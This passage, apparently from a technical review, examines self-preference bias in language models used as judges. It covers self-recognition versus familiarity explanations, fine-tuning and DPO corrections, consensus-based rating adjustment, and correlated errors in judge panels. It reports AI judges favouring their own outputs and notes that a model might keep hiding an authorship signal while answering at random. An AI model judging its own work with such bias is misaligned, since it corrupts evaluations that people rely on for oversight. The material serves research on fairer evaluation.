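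The experiment also provides little evidence on whether weakening self-recognition would reduce self-preference. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had almost no self-recognition to remove. GPT-4 had self-recognition scores of 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, and self-preference scores of 0.71 and 0.91 on the same datasets. It would have been the natural model to test, but the fine-tuning experiments didn't include it.

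### Does preference come first?

Causation could also run the other way, with a model claiming a text as its own because it thinks the text is good. Panickssery and colleagues tried to exclude this by checking whether fine-tuning had improved the models' writing. They found no improvement, as evaluators gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the originals. This rules out better summaries as the cause of the increase in self-preference, but a model could still use its opinion of a text's quality to guess who wrote it.

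In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on conversation, summaries, code and safety questions. Models recognized their own text easily when the other author was a weaker model and did worse than chance when it was a stronger one. In pairwise tests, how often a model claimed its own text closely tracked how often it called that text better. Depending on the type of text, one rate accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other.

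A tendency to claim whichever text looks better would help produce a correlation between self-recognition and self-preference. Such correlations in models that haven't been fine-tuned are therefore weaker evidence that recognition causes preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 among cases of harmful self-preference. If the judge's opinion of quality comes first, training it to stop claiming its own texts would not change its verdicts.

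But perceived quality doesn't fully explain self-recognition. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well models would recognize their own outputs against those of equally strong rivals. In the standard pairwise format, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance, 17 of them clearly so.

### The familiarity account

The competing explanation, that judges favor predictable text, comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their measure of predictability is perplexity:

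perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | preceding text))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the judge assigns to each one. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, and if every token had a probability of 1/20, it would be 20. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it, but another model's text can too.

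To test this, Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the human votes. Four of the six open models favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six models chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it.

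That is the right comparison, but it leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in the study. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer and in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other model's. The researchers couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't make the necessary probabilities available. They added newer Llama models, which also favored predictable text, but the dataset had no answers by those models, so they couldn't compare how the models judged their own text and other text.

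One of their examples shows how familiarity could lead a model to prefer its own answer without recognizing that it wrote it. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. GPT-4 may have been rewarding a habit it learned in training. If so, it would also have rewarded that habit in another model's answer.

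Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in their unlabeled story-element test. They treat this as evidence against this account, since each judge's selections followed a distinct pattern and so should have been the most familiar to it. The evidence is weak, because a pattern too faint for the judge to recognize may also be too faint to make a selection noticeably more familiar.

The effect of labels is harder to explain by familiarity. When Panickssery and colleagues labeled each XSUM summary with its source, GPT-4's preference for its own was 0.73. Swapping the labels on the same summaries lowered it to 0.32. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap only lowered it from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels hardly affected Llama 2's preference on either dataset. So a belief about authorship can affect a verdict, but these results don't show how often a judge forms such a belief without a label.

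### What should happen if recognition goes away

The two accounts make different predictions about a judge that can no longer recognize its own text. Let δ again be the quality gap between the two texts, and split b, the extra credit the judge gives its own work, into two parts:

log-odds of picking its own text = δ + c·R + k·F

Recognition, R, is how much more strongly the judge attributes its own text to itself than it does the rival text. Familiarity, F, is how much more predictable its own text is to the judge than the rival text. If recognition is the whole cause, k is zero, and if familiarity is the whole cause, c is zero.

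In the earlier example, with δ at −1 and b at 0.5, the judge picked its own text 38% of the time instead of a fair 27%. Fine-tuning that reduces R to zero and changes nothing else would lower this rate to 27% if recognition caused all of the bias, leave it at 38% if familiarity did, and lower it to 32% if each contributed half. In the last case, a developer who measured only the improvement might wrongly conclude that recognition explained all of the bias.

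Other interventions separate the accounts too:

| Intervention | If recognition is the cause | If familiarity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train the judge to claim another model's text | The favor moves to that model | The favor stays with predictable text |
| Replace the rival with an equally predictable text by another model | The judge still favors its own | The favor disappears |
| Swap the authorship labels | The favor follows the label | The favor stays with the same text |

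In practice, fine-tuning changes weights that affect both recognition and predictability, so their effects on self-preference are hard to separate. Chen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations. The resulting models had self-preference scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, lower than those of the versions that Meta and Alibaba had tuned separately. The training did not target recognition, but two models with the same training probably write more alike, which would make their texts both harder to tell apart and more equally familiar. To determine whether recognition or familiarity explains the lower scores, a study would have to measure the perplexity of the test summaries before and after training.

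### Redirecting recognition to another model

St. Amand and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B to recognize their own texts, then used them as judges on AlpacaEval's 805 requests. Each judge ranked its base model's answer alongside the other models' answers.

After pairwise training on ordinary chatbot conversations, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training with other formats or types of text had weaker and less consistent effects. Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions, although it chose its own text more often in simple pairwise comparisons. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that this was either noise or a small model's difficulty in extending a two-way choice to a ranking.

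They also trained two of the models to claim text they hadn't written. GPT-OSS learned to identify Qwen's texts as its own and then, as a judge, ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen learned to claim the texts of the larger GPT-OSS 120B and ranked its answers 0.33 places higher. Greater sensitivity to style in general wouldn't explain why the target model in particular benefited.

This is better evidence for recognition than the 2024 correlation, partly because the judges had to rank answers, a different task from the one they were trained on. But the training also repeatedly rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing Qwen's texts, so it could have learned to choose that style whatever the question, without identifying the author. A useful control would train the model to pick Qwen's texts for a neutral reason, such as sorting them into a folder, and then check whether Qwen rises in the rankings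 just as much.

St. Amand and colleagues didn't measure whether the new rankings were more accurate or less accurate than the old ones. The judge may also still favor its own text, even though it ranks the newly claimed model higher.

### How much recognition current models have

Removing self-recognition can help only if the judge can recognize its own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found very little self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model read one text at a time and judged whether it had written it. Each had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been 90% accurate. The models' average accuracy was 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words.

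When the models had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about chance. On the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their guesses, although those models had written 40% of the texts. Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference and suggest familiar stylistic patterns as a more plausible cause.

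Their test is harder than the one a pairwise judge faces, though. Two texts side by side give the model something to compare, and St. Amand and colleagues found higher recognition in that format. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference, too, was much stronger in pairwise comparison than when judges checked individual requirements, and they suggest easier recognition as a possible reason. (A direct comparison would also expose differences in familiarity, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

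A model's answer about authorship may also reflect caution. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning leaned toward "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea." A model trained to avoid unsupported claims could score badly on a self-recognition test even if it processes its own text differently from other text.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities, which is low when a model is confident about what comes next. Five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was most confident when reading its own. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

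To find out when this appears in training, they examined OLMo-3 32B, which has checkpoints available from successive training stages. The base model, trained only to predict text, was almost equally confident about its own answers and those of other models. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, it was more confident about its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. In the user's part, where a judge normally reads the texts it has to compare, it was less confident about its own text than about others'. After DPO, it was more confident about its own text in every position. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap.

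The result comes from one model, and each training stage built on the earlier ones, so it can't show what DPO would do alone. It does show that a form of recognition can emerge from ordinary training that includes no questions about authorship. If a developer removed this recognition from a judge, further ordinary training might therefore bring it back.

G. and Lindsey's measure is also close to what Wataoka and colleagues call familiarity, which makes the two accounts harder to separate. Answering a question about authorship seems to involve more than familiarity. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short texts. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries at normal settings, but close to zero for famous passages it had memorized, even though those passages were highly predictable to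 it. Having a judge compare such a passage with its own writing would be a good test, because familiarity would favor the famous passage and recognition would favor the judge's own text.

### Training recognition away

The 2024 method needs only a change of labels to train recognition down. If the labels are random, the correct answer points to the model's own summary half the time. With p as the probability the model gives its own summary, the expected loss is

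expected loss = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the model toward guessing. Reversing the labels would be a mistake, because the loss would then be −log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0. The model would learn to attribute its own work to others, and if recognition drives preference, it would begin to underrate that work. Training GPT-3.5 on length accidentally had much the same effect.

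Random labels have a weakness of their own. A model can reach p = 0.5 by losing the information about who wrote a text, or by keeping that information and ignoring it when someone asks. G. and Lindsey give a reason to worry about this. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer, and then altered its stored representation of the user's question until the verdict flipped. The part of the change that lay along the model's internal signals of surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. The task differs from choosing between two summaries. Still, it suggests that a model could learn to answer authorship questions at random and keep the more basic signal that its own text is familiar. (Interventions on a model's internal sense of authorship try to reach such information without retraining.)

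Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, trained models with random authorship labels to study emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns from a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They built 2,000 pairs of summaries, each with one by the model and one by Claude, and assigned the "correct" answer at random.

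In Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, this training made the misalignment worse, whether it came before or after the harmful examples. The researchers couldn't measure the effect in GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's safety checks rejected every version that had gone through both kinds of training. Training with correct authorship labels reduced misalignment. When it came after the harmful examples, it lowered GPT-4.1's average misalignment score from 0.49 to nearly the original model's 0.03, although training on correct financial advice, medical advice or general knowledge worked about as well. When it came before them, it was the only one of the four kinds of training that improved all of GPT-4.1's misalignment measures.

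These results are limited evidence that training a judge on random authorship labels could have side effects. The models trained on random labels had all received harmful examples too, so the results don't show that random labels would damage a judge that hadn't seen such examples. The comparison tasks also had correct answers, so they don't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of random labels. Random answers to any question might teach a model that its replies needn't fit the evidence. Training models on random labels for something like word counts would show whether authorship matters.

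Tagade and colleagues measured misalignment but didn't test how their models judged text. No published study appears to have trained a judge to recognize its own text less well and then measured the effect on its judging. Such a study would need a judge that recognizes its own text and favors it over equally poor text by other models. It would also need to mix the random authorship labels with quality comparisons that have known answers, so that the judge doesn't learn to guess. It would mainly measure how often the judge still picks its own text when that text is better, because a judge that had learned to guess would also stop favoring itself.

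## Training a judge on impartial verdicts

A developer can also train the judge on impartial verdicts without changing its ability to recognize its own writing. Each training example is a comparison that includes the judge's own text, labeled with an uninvolved panel's choice. The method depends on the panel being right, especially about pairs where it disagrees with the judge.

### How DPO moves a verdict

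Barzdukas and colleagues used DPO for this. Each example has a prompt q, which contains the article and the two summaries, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. *FairJudge* writes the loss for verdicts as

loss = −log σ(β · [log π(y⁺|q) − log π(y⁻|q) − log π₀(y⁺|q) + log π₀(y⁻|q)])

π(y|q) is the probability that the judge in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|q) is the probability from a frozen copy of the judge as it was before training. σ is the same function as before, which turns any number into a probability. β is a constant, 0.1 in this run, and a small β lets the judge move far from its original verdicts before the loss levels off.

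The first two terms in the brackets are the judge's current log-odds of choosing the panel's favorite, and the last two subtract its original log-odds, so the loss depends only on the change in log-odds.

In the example of the article on Edinburgh's trams, the panel preferred GPT-3.5's summary, so Llama's own summary is the rejected answer. Suppose Llama initially gives GPT-3.5's summary a probability of 0.4. The table shows that probability as training raises it, and the last column shows how strongly the loss pushes the log-odds at each point.

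| Probability of GPT-3.5's summary | Shift in log-odds | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (before training) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.653 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 | 2.60 | 0.571 | 0.044 |

The verdict changes between the first row and the second, but the loss barely changes and the push stays almost as strong. The initial push doesn't depend on the starting probability either. It is the same for a pair on which Llama gave GPT-3.5's summary a probability of 0.02 as for one on which it gave 0.45, so the second verdict will flip long before the first. The flip rate after a short training run therefore depends partly on how close the verdicts were to begin with.

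### The DPO run

Barzdukas and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + (a/r)·B·A

W is one of the model's weight matrices, and A and B are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The rank r and the scaling constant a were both 64, so the product was added to W without rescaling. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter trains about 524,000 values instead of 16.8 million.

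The panel consisted of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the prompt hid who wrote each summary. Training ran for three epochs (passes through the examples).

| Original verdict | Direction of a flip | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate self-preference | own text → other text | 49% |
| Legitimate self-preference | own text → other text | 11% |
| Unbiased agreement | other text → own text | 8% |

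Training changed nearly half of the verdicts it was meant to change and about a tenth of those it was meant to preserve. A judge that had only learned to reject its own work would have changed verdicts in the first two groups at similar rates and none in the third, so this judge learned something more specific. It may have learned some of the panel's preferences, or it may have been less confident in the illegitimate verdicts from the start, so that a similar shift overturned more of them.

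Memorization could also have contributed. Barzdukas and colleagues say they trained on "all examples" of the three groups they report results for, and they describe no held-out test set. If the judge was scored on its training pairs, the figures don't measure its performance on new articles, which would probably be worse. The judge would also have failed to learn half of the corrections it was shown.

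That failure may only reflect how little DPO training the judge had. People checked 283 panel decisions, and if those were also the training set, three epochs in batches of eight come to about 106 updates, at a learning rate that is low for a LoRA adapter. The study used DPO as a baseline for its steering vectors, and a longer run might have flipped more verdicts of every kind.

The 49% is also based on few cases. The rates at which people agreed with the panel, overall and in each group, imply that illegitimate cases made up 11% to 22% of the checked decisions, or roughly 31 to 62 pairs. The 49% would then be about 15 to 30 changed verdicts.

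The training set also left out pairs in which Llama had rejected its own summary but the panel preferred it, so every correction favored the other summary. The legitimate cases, where the preferred answer is Llama's own summary, offset this to some extent. But they only confirm verdicts that Llama had already given, so nothing in the data taught it to stop underrating its own summaries.

Barzdukas and colleagues tried a second baseline, a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference. It reportedly changed none of the illegitimate verdicts, 88% of the unbiased agreements and all of the legitimate self-preferences. If so, the warned judge chose against the panel almost every time. A judge would need as much information about the panel's taste to disagree that consistently as to agree that consistently, so a scoring error seems more likely. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on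 whether DPO beats a good prompt.

### Shared training data and rewritten answers

Chen and colleagues trained both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, UltraChat-200k, a collection of conversations generated by ChatGPT. This training included no verdicts. Each model then judged its own answers against the other's on 500 AlpacaEval requests. The table gives the DBG scores in points, measured against the gold panel.

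| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned on UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuned by Meta or Alibaba | 6.1 | 7.6 |

(The paper's text calls the models in both the first and last rows "Instruct", which is evidently a slip in the first case.)

Llama's score fell by 8.4 points, or 42 verdicts out of 500. Qwen's fell by one point, or five verdicts, which could easily be chance. The comparison with the commercial versions is more striking, but they differ from the UltraChat versions in both training method and data.

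Fine-tuning also changed the answers, so the judges in each row graded different texts. It probably made the judges more competent as well. A base model needs worked examples in its prompt before it can judge at all, and some of its 10.5 points may come from guessing. The gold panel also included GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. Training on ChatGPT's conversations may have moved both judges toward an OpenAI style that the panel also preferred, which would lower their scores without making them fairer. Having all three versions of Llama judge the same set of answers would separate a change in the judge from a change in the texts.

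In another experiment, Chen and colleagues left the judges unchanged and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel, which left two members and no majority when they disagreed. With attractive rewrites, the base Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the base Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. With humorous rewrites, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 8.4 to 5.9, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's fell from 2.0 to 1.2.

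Chen and colleagues conclude that style accounts for part of the bias and that content may account for the rest. But a strong model that rewrites a weak model's answers is also likely to improve them. If Llama-3.1-8B's original answers deserved to win 31% of the time, a judge that guessed at random would have a bias score of 19 points (50 − 31). If the rewritten answers deserved to win 43% of the time, the same judge would score 7. Better answers alone could therefore lower the score by 12 points, which is about the largest drop in the experiment. Chen and colleagues compared numerical representations of the texts to check that rewriting preserved their meaning, but that check can't detect an improvement in quality.

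### Pulling ratings toward a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to adjust the ratings of each judge on a panel toward the panel's average, without using human labels. Their method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment (*UDA*), changes the judges' ratings but not their model weights.

It builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison between models i and j, the rating of model i changes by

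R_i ← R_i + K·(r − p)

r is 1 if model i won and 0 if it lost, p is the probability of winning that the current ratings imply, and K is a constant, normally 32. Between two models with equal ratings, p is 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

UDA replaces K and r with values chosen for each comparison:

R_i ← R_i + K_ij·(s_i − p)

The network chooses K_ij and s_i using numerical representations of the two candidate answers and the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If one candidate closely resembles the judge's own answer, the network can make the comparison count for less (a smaller K_ij) or replace a clear win with a partial one (an s_i between 0 and 1). The published formula has no term for the judge's actual verdict, but the verdict presumably enters somewhere, because the judges that gave DeepSeek-R1 its highest and lowest ratings before the correction still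 do so afterwards.

The network learns by minimizing

loss = w₁·Σₖ‖Rₖ − G‖² + w₂·‖R̄ − G‖² + w₃·Σₖ(1 − corr(Rₖ, G))

Rₖ is the list of adjusted ratings from judge k, R̄ is the average of those lists, and G, the consensus, is the average of the judges' original ratings. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ balance the three terms. The first term pulls each judge's ratings toward the consensus, the second pulls the judges' average toward it, and the third rewards each judge for ordering and spacing the models as the consensus does. A judge's rating of itself should therefore move toward the consensus, whether it started above or below.

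Ten models answered 500 prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark and judged one another's answers, producing 450,000 verdicts for training. Zhang and colleagues then applied the network, without retraining, to 100 new prompts for which they had human preferences. Disagreement among the judges, measured by the standard deviation of the ratings each model received, fell from 194 points to 71. The judges' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

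About four fifths of that improvement came from two judges, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4-Flash, whose original ratings barely correlated with the human ones. Their correlations rose from −0.17 to 0.45 and from 0.11 to 0.77, so UDA is good at improving bad judges. But the average of all ten judges' original ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.89, which is higher than the typical judge's correlation after correction. Anyone who has ratings from all ten judges can average them, so UDA is mainly useful when only one judge is available for new prompts.

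The correction appears to have a large effect on self-preference. Before it, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. GPT-4o was at the low extreme and GLM-4-Flash at the high one.

| | GLM-4-Flash, before | GLM-4-Flash, after | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of itself | 1,118 | 1,004 | 821 | 930 |
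| Average rating by the other nine | 714 | 966 | 1,039 | 1,100 |
| Human rating | 718 | 718 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

GLM-4-Flash's rating of itself fell by 114 points, while the other judges' ratings of it rose by 252. Those judges had agreed with people almost exactly before the correction, but afterwards they overrated GLM-4-Flash by about 250 points. Much of this is because UDA compressed the whole scale. The gap between the average ratings of the best and worst models shrank from 908 points to 478, which makes every disagreement look smaller. As a share of that range, GLM-4-Flash's excess still fell from 44% to 8%, but GPT-4o's shortfall grew from 24% to 36%. UDA is designed to correct both overrating and underrating, but in this test it corrected the judge that overrated itself and did little for the one that underrated itself.

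Zhang and colleagues argue that the comparison with the judge's own answer is essential. They report that when they removed that information, the judges agreed with one another slightly more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, a "false consensus". This drop is doubtful, because the ratings the paper lists for this version correlate with the human ratings at between 0.80 and 0.90 for every judge. If the drop were real, it would be an important warning about training for agreement.

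They also offer a proof that moving toward the consensus can't increase the judges' total error. In its simplified setting, a judge's error e in rating some model becomes

e′ = λ·e + (1 − λ)·ē

where ē is the average error of all the judges and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose three judges have errors of +60, −20 and +20 points. With λ at 0.5, the errors become +40, 0 and +20, and the total size falls from 100 to 60. If the errors are +60, 0 and 0, they become +40, +10 and +10. The total is still 60, and two judges that were exactly right are now wrong. The total falls only when some judges err upward and others downward. An error that all the judges share stays where it is.

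The ratings of Claude 3.5 are probably an example of this. People rated it last of the ten models, at 664, but every judge rated it at least 230 points higher. The judges' average rating was 1,089 before the correction and 1,109 after it.

### When the panel is wrong

Both methods assume that combining several judges cancels out their mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

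Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured where current models fall between these extremes. They compared judges' verdicts with trusted labels, calculated the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors, and converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from three companies, were each right about 92% of the time on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Correcting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation among frontier models. On a set of safety pairs, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average member.

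Adding weaker open models brought in more independent judgments, but the larger mixed panel was less accurate on RewardBench (91.5%) than the three strong models (93.3%). For labeling training data, accuracy matters more than independence for its own sake.

Keeping only the examples on which the panel is unanimous is a tempting fix. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The majority of the judges matched the majority of people on 72.0% of the questions. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is a real improvement but far below the 99.99% that independent judges would reach. (Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so error rates on ordinary tasks may be lower.)

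The effect of such errors on the trained judge depends on whether they follow a pattern. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) makes this point about strong models trained on weaker models' labels. Suppose the panel picks the worse summary at random in 26% of cases, about as often as Chen and colleagues' panel disagreed with people. The average DPO loss is then lowest when σ(β × shift) is 0.74. With β at 0.1, that is a shift of about 10 in log-odds toward the better summary, so the judge can still learn the right verdict even though about a quarter of the labels are wrong.

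If the panel instead errs whenever the worse summary is longer, the judge learns from the wrong labels to prefer length. Majority voting removes mostly random errors, because judges that err at random rarely err together. The errors that remain are disproportionately ones the judge can learn to imitate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that a judge trained on a single teacher's verdicts can pick up the teacher's preference for long answers, for answers in a certain position and for the teacher's own answers.

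A panel of judges can also favor a model that isn't on the panel. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Models from different companies can also be related if one company trains its model on the output of another's. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that models trained this way keep recognizable traces of the models that produced the output.

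This matters for the DPO run because Phi-4, one of the three gold judges, may share a style with the rival summaries. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic text, much of it from OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and the rival summaries came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If Phi-4 favors OpenAI's style, some of Llama's verdicts were labeled "illegitimate" because of Phi-4's bias, and training would pass that bias on to Llama. A first check would be to compare how often each gold judge voted for GPT-3.5.

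The cost of such errors is easy to estimate. Let S be how often the judge agrees with the panel and g how often the panel agrees with people. If the two are independent, the assumption behind a similar correction in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), then

agreement with people = S·g + (1 − S)·(1 − g)

A judge that matched Chen and colleagues' panel 90% of the time would match people 69% of the time (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26). On the illegitimate cases in the DPO run, the panel agreed with people only 43.8% of the time (g = 0.438). Llama disagreed with the panel on all of these cases before training, so it agreed with people on 56% of them. Training flipped 49% of those verdicts, after which the formula gives 50% agreement with people. The difference is well within the error for such a small sample, but there is no sign that the corrected verdicts were better.

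Better labels for these cases would take little work, because only the 31 to 62 disputed pairs need closer attention. Llama and the panel agreed on the other two groups, and people sided with them there 85% to 90% of the time. Barzdukas and colleagues have human verdicts on the disputed pairs from their check of the panel. They could repeat the DPO run with those verdicts as the preferred answers and hold back a set of articles for testing.

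## Separately trained evaluator models

A dedicated evaluator only grades, so it has no answers of its own to favor. But developers usually make one by training an existing chat model on verdicts or answers from another model, the teacher. The evaluator can inherit a preference from either model. Llama's summaries may still be unusually predictable to an evaluator trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which case the familiarity account predicts that it would favor them. If a teacher favors its own answers, its verdicts can train the evaluator to favor them too, which is the concern with JudgeLM. Neither case is strictly self-preference, because the judge and the writer are different models, but the effect on a ranking would be the same.

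### Training a judge to resist misleading cues

Much of the work on fairer evaluators concerns cues other than authorship. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves self-preference off its list of 12 cues: length, cited authorities, attractive formatting, assertive tone, flattery, emotional tone, concrete detail, a claim that most people prefer one answer, a phrase between the answers that suggests second thoughts, position, mentions of gender, and mentions of race.

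Their test, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs in which people have already picked the better answer. For the stylistic cues, Gemini-2.0-Flash adds the cue to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. A stronger Gemini model then checks that the better answer is still better. The main measure is

bias sensitivity = (correct verdicts that become wrong with the cue) / (all verdicts that were correct without it)

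Specialized training did not make judges safer by this measure. Three evaluators trained to write verdicts, JudgeLM-7B, Auto-J-13B and Prometheus-7B, had sensitivities between 31.6% and 42.4%, compared with 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, and 26.9% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Zhou and colleagues then trained their own evaluators. They took ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o write extra rejected answers, each with a subtle error and a prominent cue. One user had asked, "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The preferred answer was 4 in a spooky voice, and the added answer declared that the result was "undoubtedly" 666. GPT-4o also checked that the preferred answer was still the best, and this step removed 11.9% of the added answers. One of those was a neatly formatted guide to productive arguments, which turned out to be better than the preferred reply. (For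 position and the two cues outside the answers, the researchers changed the prompt instead.)

Judges that write verdicts first learned from a small set of GPT-4o's worked examples, 100 per cue. Reinforcement learning followed, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes four verdicts on the same pair and earns 1 for each one that matches the label and 0 for each one that doesn't, with a deduction of 0.5 for a badly formatted reply. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

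advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If only one of the four verdicts is right, it has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, so training makes the reasoning behind the right verdict more likely. If all four are right, every advantage is zero. The judge therefore learns mainly from pairs it judges correctly only some of the time.

Judges that output a score learned by contrast. Let s⁺ be the score of the preferred answer, s⁻ the score of the ordinary rejected answer and cᵢ the scores of the rejected answers with cues. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

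loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σᵢ e^(cᵢ/τ)) ]

with τ set to 0.5. Suppose the judge gives the spooky 4 a score of 2, an ordinary wrong answer 1, and the confident 666 a score of 2. The loss is 0.76, and it pushes the score of the 666 answer down about seven times as hard as that of the ordinary wrong answer. Lowering the 666 answer's score to 0 would reduce the loss to 0.14.

### What the training achieved

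Zhou and colleagues compared their method with OffsetBias, an earlier dataset whose rejected answers contain serious errors but look good on the surface. The last column gives the average score on four general tests of judging ability: RewardBench, JudgeBench, RMB and RM-Bench. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Bias sensitivity | General tests |
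|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes verdicts | none | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 52.6 |
| | ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 64.3 |
| | with OffsetBias | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 63.6 |
| | with cue examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gives scores | ordinary pairs | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 72.9 |
| | with OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 73.5 |
| | with cue examples | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
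| Llama-3.1-8B, gives scores | ordinary pairs | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 72.4 |
| | with OffsetBias | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 | 71.5 |
| | with cue examples | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 72.4 |

Compared with training on ordinary pairs, training with the cue examples cut bias sensitivity by about half in the judge that writes verdicts and by nearly two thirds or more in the judges that give scores. General ability stayed about the same on average, but accuracy on JudgeBench fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points in all three judges.

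The comparison with OffsetBias isn't entirely even. Zhou and colleagues included reinforcement learning when training their version of the verdict-writing judge, while the OffsetBias version learned from examples alone. For the Qwen judge that gives scores, they also trained a version on their own data with the same loss they had used for OffsetBias. Its sensitivity was 14.4%, compared with 29.6% for the OffsetBias version, so most of the advantage for that judge comes from the data. But those data contain the same 12 kinds of cue as the test, and OffsetBias wasn't designed around those cues.

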